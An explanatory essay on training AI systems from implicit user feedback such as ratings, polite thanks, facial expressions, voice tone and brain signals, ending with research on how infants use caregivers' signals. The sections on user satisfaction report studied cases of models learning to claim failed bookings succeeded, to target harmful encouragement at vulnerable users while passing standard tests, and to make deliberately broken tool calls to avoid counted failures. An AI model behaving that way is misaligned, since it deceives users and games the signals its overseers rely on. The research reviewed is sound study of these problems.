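Users' satisfaction was a poorer guide. A rival method that treated answers users liked as the better ones lowered the WildBench score from 48.7 to 37.9 in two rounds. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the method's reliance on a fixed set of answers. Liu and colleagues noticed that users often praised a model for going along with an improper request, and that some did so to encourage it to do more harm. A model trained to repeat whatever users praised would therefore become easier to jailbreak.

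### Thanks, silence and the polite give-up

Politeness can mislead a learner even when the user means well. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small language models work by day and train each night on the attempts a judge accepted. In most of the experiments, the models shopped in a simulated store for simulated customers, and a score from 0 to 100 measured how well their purchases matched the requests. The models scored about 13 before training. Those trained on attempts confirmed by the store's own score reached about 62 within a week.

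A deployed system wouldn't have that score, so Kongsilp instead used a second small model that read only the customer's request and reaction. In one case, a customer wanted loafers in size 6.5, and the shopping model bought nothing. The customer thanked it warmly for trying and left. The second model rated this reaction 100, the top mark, with 92 per cent confidence, and the failed attempt became a training example. Three of five models trained on these ratings fell to scores between 0 and 3 after the first night because they had mostly stopped buying anything.

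The next version of the reader first checked whether a user's reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It no longer counted silence, vague replies, thanks for the effort or moving on without comment as verdicts, so the model learned nothing from them. With this change, the reader misclassified 1.0 per cent of give-ups and polite complaints as success, down from 15.8 per cent, but it also missed more real approval.

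Four of five models trained with it scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 of models trained on true outcomes. The fifth learned from a single give-up on its first night and fell to 0. By day 60 the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although few of their lessons were mistaken. They had received about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for the models trained on true outcomes. Kongsilp could not say whether having fewer lessons caused the decline.

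Reading customers' replies more accurately can't help when the customers don't know what happened. Kongsilp's last experiment used a customer-service test in which the result is recorded in a database that customers never see. Customers sincerely thanked the agent for cancelling flights it had not cancelled. The reader understood them correctly, but 80 per cent of the resulting lessons were failures. After training on these lessons, the larger of two models completed 4 per cent of the test tasks, down from 23 per cent. Training on true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13 per cent.

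These models are very small, and in the shop they mostly learned to finish a purchase. But the much larger model that labelled the reader's training data also misread politeness, taking about half of the politely unhappy reactions for approval even though it had written them itself. Kongsilp suggests also watching what people do, since customers who politely give up don't buy anything, and those who get an item they don't want return it. For the letting agent, the equivalent would be rewriting the letter before sending it.

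Users don't always express dissatisfaction in their replies. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed that ChatGPT was flattering them and stopped conversing with it, using it only for practical tasks. A system that learns from conversations would get less feedback from these users, and relatively more from people who enjoy the flattery.

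### Training a model to please its users

A model can learn to get good reactions by changing the user's mind instead of improving its answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of training, the updated model held new conversations and collected new ratings.

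The experiments covered four settings, which were talking through personal problems, booking travel, advising someone who is considering something harmful, and answering political questions. When the booking tool failed, users tended to give the model bad ratings for admitting it, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In the conversations about personal problems, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted it to.

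In a further experiment, only 2 per cent of users rewarded such encouragement. The model learned to give it to those users and to treat everyone else properly. It could tell the two groups apart by using background information in the conversation. To see why training produces this pattern, suppose 98 users in 100 reward honest advice with 1 point and encouragement with 0, while the other two do the reverse. Giving everyone honest advice earns 98 points and giving everyone encouragement earns 2, but giving each user the response they reward earns 100.

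Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. The targeting also made the behaviour hard to detect. When 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

The obvious remedies only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety data improved the model's safety scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when this data made up three-quarters of the training material. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, the model being trained then stopped lying outright but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

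Williams and colleagues tested no real users, partly for ethical reasons, but later evidence fills some of the gap. In 2025, GPT-4o became more flattering after an update in which its developer added users' ratings to the training signal. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on interactions with real programmers. It originally discarded attempts in which the model had called a software tool incorrectly. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so that the failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. It also found that the model was asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Neither behavior changed what anyone believed, but in both cases a deployed model learned to avoid bad feedback without doing better work.

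*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, Britain and India. The experiments measure how often models use manipulative tactics and, separately, how much people's beliefs and decisions change. The models were already trained, so the experiments can't show which kind of training feedback made a model manipulative.

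### Whether richer replies make manipulation harder

A user's written reply can expose a deception that a thumbs-up would reward. For example, a traveller who writes "you said it was booked, but I have no confirmation" gives the AI system a reason to doubt its earlier success. But until the traveller discovers the problem, a warm and detailed thank-you teaches the system the same wrong lesson as a thumbs-up, perhaps more precisely.

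El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, come closest to testing the question directly. They trained two models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for an audience of 20 simulated people. Each person read two messages, wrote down some thoughts and chose one of the messages. Some versions of the models learned only to imitate the message most people chose, while others also learned to predict the written thoughts.

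| Average change after training | Choices only | Choices and written thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate over the original model, sales | +3.2 points | +3.2 points |
| Win rate over the original model, elections | +3.3 points | +4.0 points |
| Win rate over the original model, social media | +4.1 points | +5.0 points |
| Messages with harmful content, across five measures | +1.0 points | +1.0 points |

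The five measures include misdescribed products and disinformation, and they rose even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Results varied a good deal. When the feedback included written thoughts, disinformation in one model's social media posts rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent, while in the other's it fell. On average, the richer feedback made the messages slightly more persuasive in two of the three settings and no more honest. The audience could explain what appealed to them, but they had only the messages to judge by, so they could not correct a false claim that sounded good.

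Rich replies also give the model more information about the person. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for learning what each user wants, but concedes that a model with a detailed picture of someone's biases and emotional weak points could tailor its persuasion to that person and gradually shift their preferences. Models can adapt to one person quickly. In a test by Kleine Buening and colleagues, a model adapted using 50 replies from a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, and an AI judge then preferred its answers over 85 per cent of the time. A model could adapt just as quickly to a user who likes to be told they are right.

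Flattery might lead users to reveal information that could be used to manipulate them. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a user who keeps returning to an agreeable assistant to talk about quarrels with other people, and reveals more each time. The paper presents this as a mechanism to test, and says existing studies do not establish all of it.

On this evidence, richer replies make manipulation harder when the user can check the result and the learner uses the reply to work out what went wrong, but easier when the user can't check or the learner's aim is to be liked. SDPO does not avoid the problem of aiming to be liked. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their training raises the hidden reward of whichever user is replying. They warn that it can't by itself distinguish harmless wishes from attempts to steer the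 model towards unsafe behaviour.

One suggestion is to add principles to the prompt that the model uses when it re-scores an answer, to guide how it interprets the user's reply. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) proposes one such principle, that a system should not treat a user's agreement or praise as evidence that a claim is true. Under that rule, if an agent thanks the assistant for the rent letter, the assistant could learn which tone the agent likes, but not that the tenant will notice the new rent.

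## Faces, voices and gestures as feedback to machines

Before they type anything, people often react to a letter by frowning, sighing, leaning towards the screen or saying "okay" in a flat voice. Affective cues like these are usually implicit feedback, since few people intend them to teach the machine.

The assistant could infer from the letting agent's frown how bad the letter is, since a deep frown suggests a worse fault than a raised eyebrow. It could also infer what the fault is from the frown's timing or the direction of the agent's gaze. But the agent could be frowning because of a headache, whereas a rating of 2 is at least about the letter. Before it can use a frown, a learner has to separate how bad the fault is, what the fault is and the person's mood.

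### Learning a task from people's faces

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made this easier by first recording people's reactions to a task whose rewards the researchers already knew. Seventeen people watched a simulated bus drive around a grid. The bus earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Participants' pay rose with the bus's score, so they had a reason to care about it. The researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research, and did not ask them to teach.

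Software extracted head movements and facial muscle activity from the videos. A neural network then learned to use a short stretch of this data to predict whether the bus had just scored +6, −1 or −5. The stretch included some time after the event because people take a moment to react. The network received no information about the map, so the researchers could also try it on other tasks.

The next step was to use the network where the learner doesn't know the rewards. The learner considers every way of assigning the three rewards to the three kinds of object, and updates its beliefs with

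P(rewards | events, reactions) ∝ P(events | reactions, rewards) × P(rewards)

If people's faces look the way they did after big losses whenever the bus hits a certain object, it becomes more likely that the object is worth −5.

Cui and colleagues scored the resulting rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Guessing averages 0. Six of the researchers first tried the task themselves, using videos that disguised the objects. Their average τ was 0.21, or about 60 per cent of pairs in the right order, and only one did significantly better than guessing. The network also did better than guessing on new recordings of the people it had trained on.

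In a live test with ten new people, the bus changed its driving according to their faces. It earned more than a randomly driven bus in nine of the ten sessions. The researchers also adapted the network to judge a robot arm sorting rubbish, using recordings of 14 of the original participants. When they averaged the results across people, the network ranked eight attempts with a τ of 0.70.

The set-up made a frown much less ambiguous. Participants focused on the task in an isolated room, so they had little else to react to, and their pay depended on the score, which gave them a reason to care about it. The learner also knew the three possible objects in advance. None of these conditions would hold for a letting agent at a busy desk.

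### Asking trainers to use their faces

A larger study, *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), tested what happens when people know that their facial expressions count as feedback. In it, 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam trained a program to play a version of Super Mario Bros, and the researchers analysed data from 498 of them. The visitors used TAMER, a method in which a trainer presses one key for approval and another for disapproval, and the program learns to choose actions that it predicts the trainer will approve of. They pressed the keys often at first but much less later, which is one reason to look for a signal that people don't tire of giving.

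The researchers told some trainers that their facial expressions would train the program too, although only the keys did. They expected this to distract trainers and make the program learn worse, but they report no result on that prediction. Trainers who were told this pressed the keys about as often as the others.

The instruction did make faces easier to read, because trainers exaggerated their expressions. Using two seconds of video around each key press, a model could tell approval from disapproval 66 per cent of the time without the instruction and 70 per cent with it. Showing trainers a leaderboard of their friends' and relatives' scores raised accuracy to 73 per cent, and combining the leaderboard with the instruction raised it to 78 per cent.

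Li and colleagues then replayed the training sessions with the model's predictions in place of the key presses. For three of the four groups, the program did only a little better than with random feedback. For the group with both the instruction and the leaderboard, it scored about 10, compared with about 20 when the replay used the true direction of every key press. Even this result depended on the keys, because the presses determined when the model analyzed the face.

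### Whether people show what they notice

The argument for learning from affective cues has four premises:

1. People produce them often.
2. Producing them takes no effort.
3. They are hard to fake.
4. They track what people value.

If all four were true, a machine could get steady, free and honest feedback. Recent work with robots gives conflicting evidence on how often people react visibly to mistakes.

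In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks. It made 43 errors in front of customers, such as brewing without a capsule, and people reacted to 42 of them. But many of the same reactions were common when nothing had gone wrong.

| Reaction | Share of errors | Share of interactions, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
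| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Looking away | 23% | 56% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |

The two columns count different things, so any comparison between them is rough. A grimace or a helping hand was strong evidence of an error, but a smile was almost useless for detecting one. People also smiled at friends, passers-by and their phones.

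The first visible reaction also came late, an average of 19 seconds after an error, with wide variation. In 19 seconds the letting agent could read most of a page, so a frown at the last line might be a late response to the first paragraph. Stiber and colleagues suggest using gaze and leaning to work out what a person is reacting to.

Being in a group made people's reactions far more informative. Groups commented usefully on 96 per cent of errors, for example by saying what had caused them, compared with 15 per cent for people on their own. Groups also talked much more about other things.

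In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) got a much less encouraging result. Forty people talked with a robot that explained recipes and sometimes interrupted, left out information or made irrelevant remarks. After each exchange, they pressed a button to say whether the robot had made a mistake. The best of several face-reading models predicted those button presses no better than chance, although the same approach worked fairly well on short clips of people looking obviously confused.

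Human raters struggled as well. Seventeen people watched 20 silent clips and classified 56 per cent correctly, while someone who answered "no mistake" every time would have got 70 per cent. Users had noticed the mistakes but often hadn't shown it. Having a button to press may have made them less likely to react in other ways.

Part of the difference between the studies comes from their methods. Stiber's coders knew when the robot had made an error and looked for a reaction, whereas Janssens's raters had to infer the error from the reaction, as a machine learning from faces would. Dropping a coffee capsule is also a more dramatic error than making an irrelevant remark about a recipe. A badly placed sentence in a letter is probably closer to the remark.

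### Effort and honesty

A spontaneous frown takes the person no effort, but making it usable as feedback may take work. Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, detected robot errors using a neck-worn camera that filmed bystanders' faces from below. Their model did especially well on new reactions from people already in its training data. Another detector, in *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025), has not been tested on entirely new people. Unlike an infant, who sees the same few faces every day, a new assistant might need each user to label some of their own reactions before it can interpret them well.

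People can also control their facial expressions easily, and hiding a reaction is even easier than exaggerating one. The museum trainers exaggerated their expressions when asked, and Cui and colleagues warn that people who know a system adapts to their reactions may change those reactions to manipulate it.

Brain signals are the best candidates for a cue that people can't fake. When someone sees an error, the electrical activity of their brain changes in a characteristic way, called an error-related potential, which electrodes on the scalp can pick up. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used this signal to train a simulated robot arm to carry an object past obstacles. A decoder estimated the probability p that the observer had seen an error, and the arm received

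total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

If p is 0.8 and α is 0.3, the brain signal lowers the reward by 0.09. The arm succeeded in 22 per cent of attempts without brain signals and in 37 per cent with α at 0.3. With α at 0.5, it became too cautious and succeeded in only 14 per cent. Results varied so widely within each setting that these differences are uncertain.

The method in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) replays recordings from an existing dataset of 12 people who had observed another robot, so nobody watched this arm. The experiments therefore show that a learner can use a noisy error signal, but they don't test how well the method would work with a live observer.

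Wearing an electrode cap also takes effort. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) avoids the need for one after training by predicting a person's brain response from an image of the road. The predictor resembles the reward model in RLHF, except that it predicts a brain response instead of a choice between two answers. Like a low rating, though, even a perfect error signal wouldn't show what was wrong.

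### From a face to a feeling to a value

A frown reflects what someone values only if the face shows the feeling and the feeling reflects the value. Psychologists disagree about how well faces show feelings.

*Emotional expressions reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), the best-known critical review, found that the facial movements people commonly link to particular emotions do not universally indicate those emotions, according to a summary by the Association for Psychological Science. For example, Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read the supposed face of fear as a sign that someone meant to attack. Barrett told The Times (2019), in *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions*, that people scowl on about 25 per cent of the occasions when they are angry.

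At such a rate, a learner would get little information from frowns. Suppose 20 of an assistant's 100 letters are bad. The letting agent frowns at a quarter of the bad ones, which is 5 letters, and for unrelated reasons at a tenth of the good ones, which is 8. Only 5 of the 13 frowns, or 38 per cent, are about a bad letter. When the agent doesn't frown, the chance that the letter is bad falls only from 20 to 17 per cent. On average, watching for a frown gives about 0.02 bits of information about whether a letter is bad, whereas a critique that picks out one fault among eight gives 3 bits.

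Even actors don't use a standard face for each emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 categories of emotion, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate consistency. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, add that research has relied heavily on posed faces, which may differ from the ones people make spontaneously.

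Some evidence does link expressions to feelings. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) collected 45,231 recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan. People's average expression during a video was a good predictor of their average reported feeling, with correlations of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. Similar facial movements went with similar feelings across these cultures, though often at different intensities. A system trained only on American faces might therefore misjudge how strongly a Japanese user feels.

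Individual faces were much less informative, and predictions from them were only modestly accurate. The researchers had also asked participants to use their faces expressively, after some people in a pilot said they had suppressed their reactions. Several of the researchers worked at Hume AI, which develops technology for measuring expression. The results are compatible with much of Barrett's criticism. A developer who watched a thousand people read the same letter might learn a lot from their faces, but an assistant watching one agent read it once would learn very little.

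Even when a machine can read a person's feeling clearly, the feeling may not reveal what the person values. The agent may wince at a letter that opens with the rent rise, because giving bad news is unpleasant, but still think tenants should see the rise at once. In the bus experiment, pay aligned people's feelings with their goals, but in ordinary life the two often differ, particularly when the right thing to do is uncomfortable.

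### Hearing hesitation and acting on it

Even when a cue is too weak to serve as a reward, it can still be a good reason to ask a question. *Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with prosody, which is the pitch, loudness and rhythm of speech. In each of 480 scenarios, an assistant had to find the best of 11 options, such as flights, for a simulated user with three unstated needs. If a flight met the most important need but left at night, the user might say "That could work" in a hesitant voice without mentioning that they preferred to travel during the day.

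Two speech models found the best option 14.3 per cent of the time from a transcript, and 15.1 per cent when they also had the audio. The researchers then had the models write down whether the user sounded satisfied and use that note to decide what to do. Success rose to 39.6 per cent, almost as high as the 40.5 per cent they reached with correct notes. The models could detect hesitation but rarely acted on it unless it was written down. Both were small, so larger models may do better.

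Five text-only models improved by an average of 36.8 percentage points when the researchers told them whether the user was satisfied, but by only 6.3 points when users stated their needs in words. The satisfaction label gave the models no information about what was wrong, but made them less likely to stop too soon. The share of conversations that ended on a worse option fell from 69.7 to 26.7 per cent. The simulated users always answered questions helpfully, and speech software gave them a clear tone of voice, so real conversations would be harder.

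Much other recent work on speech trains systems to sound right but doesn't use the user's voice as feedback. *SDiaReward* (2026) trains a reward model on 11,000 comparisons of spoken dialogues, and *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) rewards a system for matching the emotion in human recordings. In *EchoChat* (2026), the reward model uses the audio of the user's question to score whether the reply suits the feeling in the question, but the score doesn't include the user's reaction to the reply.

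*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) does train a model on the emotion that a simulated user shows after each reply, scored as +1, 0 or −1. This score carries even less information than a five-point rating. It also rewards the model for whatever pleases people, the same weakness that Williams's experiments found in thumbs-up ratings.

### Privacy and the law

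A machine can learn from people's faces only if a camera records them. The coffee robot's designers taped a line on the floor, put up signs and asked customers for consent, but a laptop camera could record an agent all day, along with anyone who walked past. Cui and colleagues warn that someone could use their method to record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without consent, then infer their beliefs or make the messages more persuasive. They add that the method may work less well for groups missing from its training data.

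Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so an employer's software may still learn from a typed complaint. In other settings, the Act requires organisations that use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it.

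According to the Act's preamble, detecting an obvious expression, such as a frown, counts as emotion recognition only if someone uses it to infer an emotion. A system like EMPATHIC turns facial movements into rewards without naming any feeling. Its developers might argue that it infers no emotion, but a regulator could reply that the reward measures displeasure. Because the letting agent is at work, an assistant that learned from their frowns could well be illegal in the EU.

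### The frown at the last line

Suppose the agent has agreed to the camera, the law allows it, and the agent frowns on reaching the last line. The frown may be a reaction to the rise or its position, but it could also be caused by a wrong date further up that the agent has only just noticed, or by a headache.

Recording many agents would help rule out the headache as the cause of the frown, since headaches don't usually start at the last line. It would not show whether agents frown at the rise or at its position, because the rise is always on the last line. To find out, the developer would have to move the rise to the top of some letters. If agents then frowned just as much at the first line, the rise itself would be the likelier cause.

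With one agent and one letter, the assistant could ask, "Is something wrong with the last line?" The agent might answer, "Say the rise first", and the frown would have led to a critique. If the assistant instead treated the frown as a penalty, it could avoid the next one by making the rise harder to notice. The tenant has the most reason to frown, but will open the letter at home, where the assistant can't see them.

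## Which caregiver signals infants use

An AI system can learn little from one person's frown. Infants have more information, because the facial expressions they see usually come with a voice, a direction of gaze and, eventually, words. Psychologists have tested which of these signals infants act on by presenting the signals separately or making them conflict.

### The visual cliff

The best-known experiment on social referencing uses a visual cliff, a table with a strong glass top. A patterned surface lies directly under the glass on one side and lower down on the other, so a crawling baby sees a drop but cannot fall. For *Maternal Emotional Signaling*, Sorce, Emde and colleagues (1985) tested 12-month-old crawlers with an apparent drop of 30 cm. They chose this height because babies in pilot work paused at the edge and looked at their mothers.

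The mothers stood on the far side and held a fixed facial expression without speaking or gesturing. Within two minutes, 74 per cent of the infants crossed if the mother looked joyful and 73 per cent if she looked interested. Only 11 per cent crossed if she looked angry, and none did if she looked afraid.

Infants mostly ignored their mothers when there was little or no drop. I-LABS's *Visual Cliff Experiment*, a summary for a general audience, reports that nearly three-quarters of the infants never looked up for advice, and that those who did look and saw a fearful face crossed anyway.

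Later experiments gave less striking results, as Tamis-LeMonda, Adolph and colleagues (2008) point out in *When Infants Take Mothers' Advice*. In a 1987 study with a drop of 25.7 cm, 63 per cent of infants stayed off the deep side even though their mothers looked happy. In a 2004 study, infants who saw positive faces took an average of 215 seconds to cross, which would have counted as a refusal under the original two-minute limit.

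Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016) also criticise the method in *Decisions at the Brink*. They argue that a 30 cm drop is not ambiguous for most 12-month-olds, who refuse to crawl over a real drop of that height. Mothers' frozen, silent faces may upset babies, which could explain why 40 per cent of them did not complete the original experiment. Many of the others crossed without looking at their mothers first.

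The glass is a further problem because it looks dangerous but feels solid. Of the 17 infants who saw a fearful face, 11 went over the edge and then came back. The researchers counted them as avoiding the drop, but on a real cliff they would have fallen. This weakens the claim that a mother's face can keep a baby from a dangerous edge. It does not account for the difference between the groups, since most infants who saw a joyful face kept going.

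### When infants take advice

Adolph's group replaced the glass with real slopes and drops, and an experimenter walked alongside to catch infants who fell. The researchers first found each infant's limit, the steepest slope or highest drop the infant could usually manage. The mothers then encouraged or discouraged their infants as they naturally would, using their faces, voices, words and gestures.

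Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues tested 24 infants aged 18 months on slopes. The infants walked down safe slopes even when their mothers told them not to, and refused to walk down risky ones even when their mothers urged them on. They followed their mothers' advice only on slopes near the limit of their ability. In a related study, 18-month-olds wearing slippery Teflon-soled shoes also followed their mothers' advice on shallow slopes.

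Karasik and colleagues then tested 30 infants on a platform with an adjustable drop of up to 90 cm. No infant's limit was above 28 cm.

| Group | Average limit | Drops at which the mother's advice made a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced crawlers, 12 months | 12.0 cm | At the limit and 6 cm below it |
| New walkers, 12 months | 5.4 cm | At the limit and at 90 cm |
| Experienced walkers, 18 months | 16.1 cm | At the limit only |

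Whatever the height, infants in all three groups, including the experienced ones, hesitated almost twice as long when their mothers discouraged them, so they seem to have noticed the advice and sometimes gone against it.

The same warning can matter more or less depending on how sure an infant already is that a drop is safe. Suppose a mother is four times as likely to say "no" at an unsafe drop as at a safe one. An infant who starts out 50 per cent sure that a drop is safe should be only 20 per cent sure after hearing "no". One who starts out 99 per cent sure should still be 96 per cent sure, and might reasonably go ahead after a pause.

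The new walkers' own judgement was poor, and their mothers' discouragement did not reliably correct it. At a drop 6 cm beyond their limit, they tried to walk off the edge on 55 per cent of trials when their mothers encouraged them and 64 per cent when their mothers discouraged them. At 90 cm, discouragement reduced their attempts from 45 to 30 per cent. Karasik and colleagues suggest that these infants did not realise they didn't know what to do. If they had, they should have relied on their mothers at every height.

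The 18-month-olds also interpreted advice rather than simply obeying it. When their mothers said things like "come on" at a drop too high to walk down, they often sat and slid or backed down feet first, which the mothers never suggested. They appear to have understood the encouragement as being about getting down and worked out how to do it themselves. When told to stay, the same infants were more likely to stay put. The groups had only 9 to 11 infants each, from mostly white, college-educated families, so the exact heights matter less than the pattern, which the slope studies also found.

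### Faces and voices

The mothers in Adolph's studies could use every kind of signal at once. In *Is visual reference necessary?* (2004), Vaish and Striano put 12-month-olds on a visual cliff while their mothers encouraged them with the face alone, the voice alone or both. Infants crossed faster when they heard the voice, with or without the face, than when they saw only the face.

One likely reason is that a baby can hear a voice while looking at the floor. The study used only positive messages, though, so it does not show that a frightened voice would stop a baby more effectively than a frightened face.

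Encouragement does not always have a measurable effect. In *Fathers' versus mothers' social referencing signals in relation to infant anxiety* (2014), 81 infants aged 10 to 15 months faced a visual cliff while one parent urged them across. The strength of the parent's encouragement was unrelated to the infants' anxiety or avoidance. Infants showed more anxiety and avoidance when their fathers looked more anxious, but not when their mothers did. The fathers' expressions were spontaneous, so their anxiety may partly have been a reaction to a nervous baby.

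Voices also have an advantage earlier in infancy. In *The Development of Infant Discrimination of Affect in Multimodal and Unimodal Stimulation*, Flom and Bahrick (2007) tested when infants can tell happy, sad and angry expressions apart. They showed each infant a film of a woman speaking with one emotion until the infant's looking time had fallen by half. They then showed the same woman saying the same words with another emotion. Infants who looked longer again had noticed the change.

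Infants noticed a change in emotion at 4 months with face and voice together, at 5 months with the voice alone, and at 7 months with the face alone. The younger infants also needed the face and voice to be in sync. Flom and Bahrick suggest that an emotion's rhythm, tempo and intensity can be both seen and heard, and that the match between the two draws a young infant's attention to the emotion.

A 4-month-old may recognize happiness only when a smile comes with a happy voice, while an adult who can already read the smile learns little more from the voice. Conveying the same thing in two ways can therefore make a signal richer for an inexperienced learner, even if it adds nothing for an expert.

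Vaillant-Molina and Bahrick (2012), in *The Role of Intersensory Redundancy in the Emergence of Social Referencing*, tested whether 32 infants aged 5½ months could use a change in someone's emotion, which takes much more than noticing it. The infants watched films in which a woman reacted happily whenever one toy moved and fearfully whenever another did. Half saw the films with sound and half without.

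Only infants who had heard the sound noticed when the researchers swapped the woman's reactions to the toys. When given the real toys, these infants directed 62 per cent of their touches to the one she had liked, while the silent group directed 53 per cent, no better than chance. Most earlier studies had found social referencing only towards the end of the first year.

The experiment can't show how much of this was due to the woman's voice. Removing the soundtrack also removed the noises of the toys, and infants initially looked at the silent films for much less time. No group heard the voice without seeing the face.

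### Tone and words

An infant can react to a tone of voice without understanding the words. Anne Fernald tested this in *Approval and disapproval* (1993) by playing approving and prohibiting phrases to 120 five-month-olds in five experiments. The phrases were in English, English-sounding nonsense, or a language the infants did not know (German, Italian or Japanese). The speakers used infant-directed speech, the exaggerated, sing-song style many adults use with babies.

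Infants smiled more at approvals and showed negative feelings more often in response to prohibitions. This held for nonsense, German and Italian as well as English, so the words could not have been responsible. The differences were small, and there were none for Japanese or for English spoken as if to an adult. There was also no consistent pattern in how long the infants looked towards the sound. Tone can therefore convey approval across some languages, but it works best when exaggerated and may not work everywhere.

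Once children understand words, the words and the tone can conflict. In *A Developmental Lexical Bias in the Interpretation of Discrepant Messages*, Friend and Becker Bryant (2000) asked children how a speaker felt when words and tone disagreed. The children's answers looked like a weighted average:

impression = w × words + (1 − w) × tone

If someone says "well done" angrily, the words might count as +1 and the tone as −1. A child who gives the words a weight of 0.7 and the tone 0.3 gets an overall impression of +0.4 and takes the remark as mild praise. With the weights swapped, the impression is −0.4. Four- and seven-year-olds gave more weight to the words, while ten-year-olds gave more to the tone.

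Young infants respond to tone, but four-year-olds, surprisingly, go mainly by the words. In *Development in Children's Interpretation of Pitch Cues to Emotions* (2011), Quam and Swingley tested whether 118 children aged 2 to 5 could tell what a speaker felt from the pitch of their voice alone. Only the four- and five-year-olds did so consistently, even though the pitch was exaggerated.

This need not contradict Fernald's results. Smiling at a warm voice is easier than working out that the speaker is pleased, and pitch is only one part of prosody. But it is a reason not to assume that a five-month-old who smiles at approval understands that the speaker approves.

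### What the reaction is about

A baby may learn from a sharp voice that something is wrong without learning what it is. An AI assistant has the same credit assignment problem when it receives a rating of 2. An infant can often solve it by looking where the speaker is looking.

Infants start connecting speech, gaze and objects early. In *Can you see what I am talking about?*, 30 four-month-olds watched films of a woman who spoke normally, spoke in reversed speech or moved her lips silently. She then looked to one side, and an object appeared there. Infants turned to the object fastest after normal speech. This suggests that they expected the speech to be about something, even though infants that age understand few words, if any.

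*Emotional Movement Kinematics Guide Twelve‐Month‐Olds' Visual, but Not Manual, Exploration* (Rutkowska, Mermier and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Mumme and Fernald (2003) that tested whether infants attach an emotional reaction to the right object. Infants watched videos of an actress who attended to an object and reacted positively, negatively or neutrally with her face and voice. They then had 30 seconds to play with the objects. Twelve-month-olds avoided an object she had reacted to negatively and played more often with another one, but ten-month-olds did not.

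The choice of another toy matters because people can catch each other's emotions. According to *Expanding Simulation Models of Emotional Understanding*, which seems to describe the same experiment, infants also showed more negative feeling after seeing a negative reaction. But they were wary of the toy the actress had been looking at, and if they had only caught her mood, they would probably have been wary of every toy.

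A later experiment by Flom and Johnson, which Vaillant-Molina and Bahrick summarise, varied where the experimenter looked. Twelve-month-olds saw her react to a toy with her face and voice. If she looked towards the toy while reacting positively, infants still preferred to look at it up to a day later. If she looked away, they showed no sign of remembering the connection between the toy and her reaction.

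In the study by Rutkowska and colleagues, by contrast, the object was obvious but the feeling was faint. They showed 54 twelve-month-olds films of actors, with their faces out of view, moving toys into a box either happily or with fear or disgust. Adults could tell the positive movements from the negative ones about 95 per cent of the time, so the films did convey emotion, but it had little effect on what the infants did. They later looked more at the toys that the actors had moved happily, but touched both kinds for the same amount of time and did not reach for either kind first.

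### Looking for information or for comfort

Most of these experiments show how infants respond to a signal, but psychologists disagree about why infants look at adults. Some think a baby at the edge of a visual cliff looks up to find out whether the drop is safe. Others think the drop upsets the baby, and it looks up for comfort, as it might reach for its mother's leg.

Ehli, Wolf and colleagues (2020) set out what each view predicts in *Determining the Function of Social Referencing*.

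| | If infants seek information | If infants seek comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Whom they should look at more | An unfamiliar person | A familiar person, such as the mother |
| How looking should change as the threat grows | It should fall, because the danger is clearer | It should rise, because they are more upset |

Supporters of the information view expect infants to look more at strangers, partly because infants need longer to interpret an unfamiliar person's reactions. In a laboratory, the stranger is also usually the experimenter, who seems to know what is going on.

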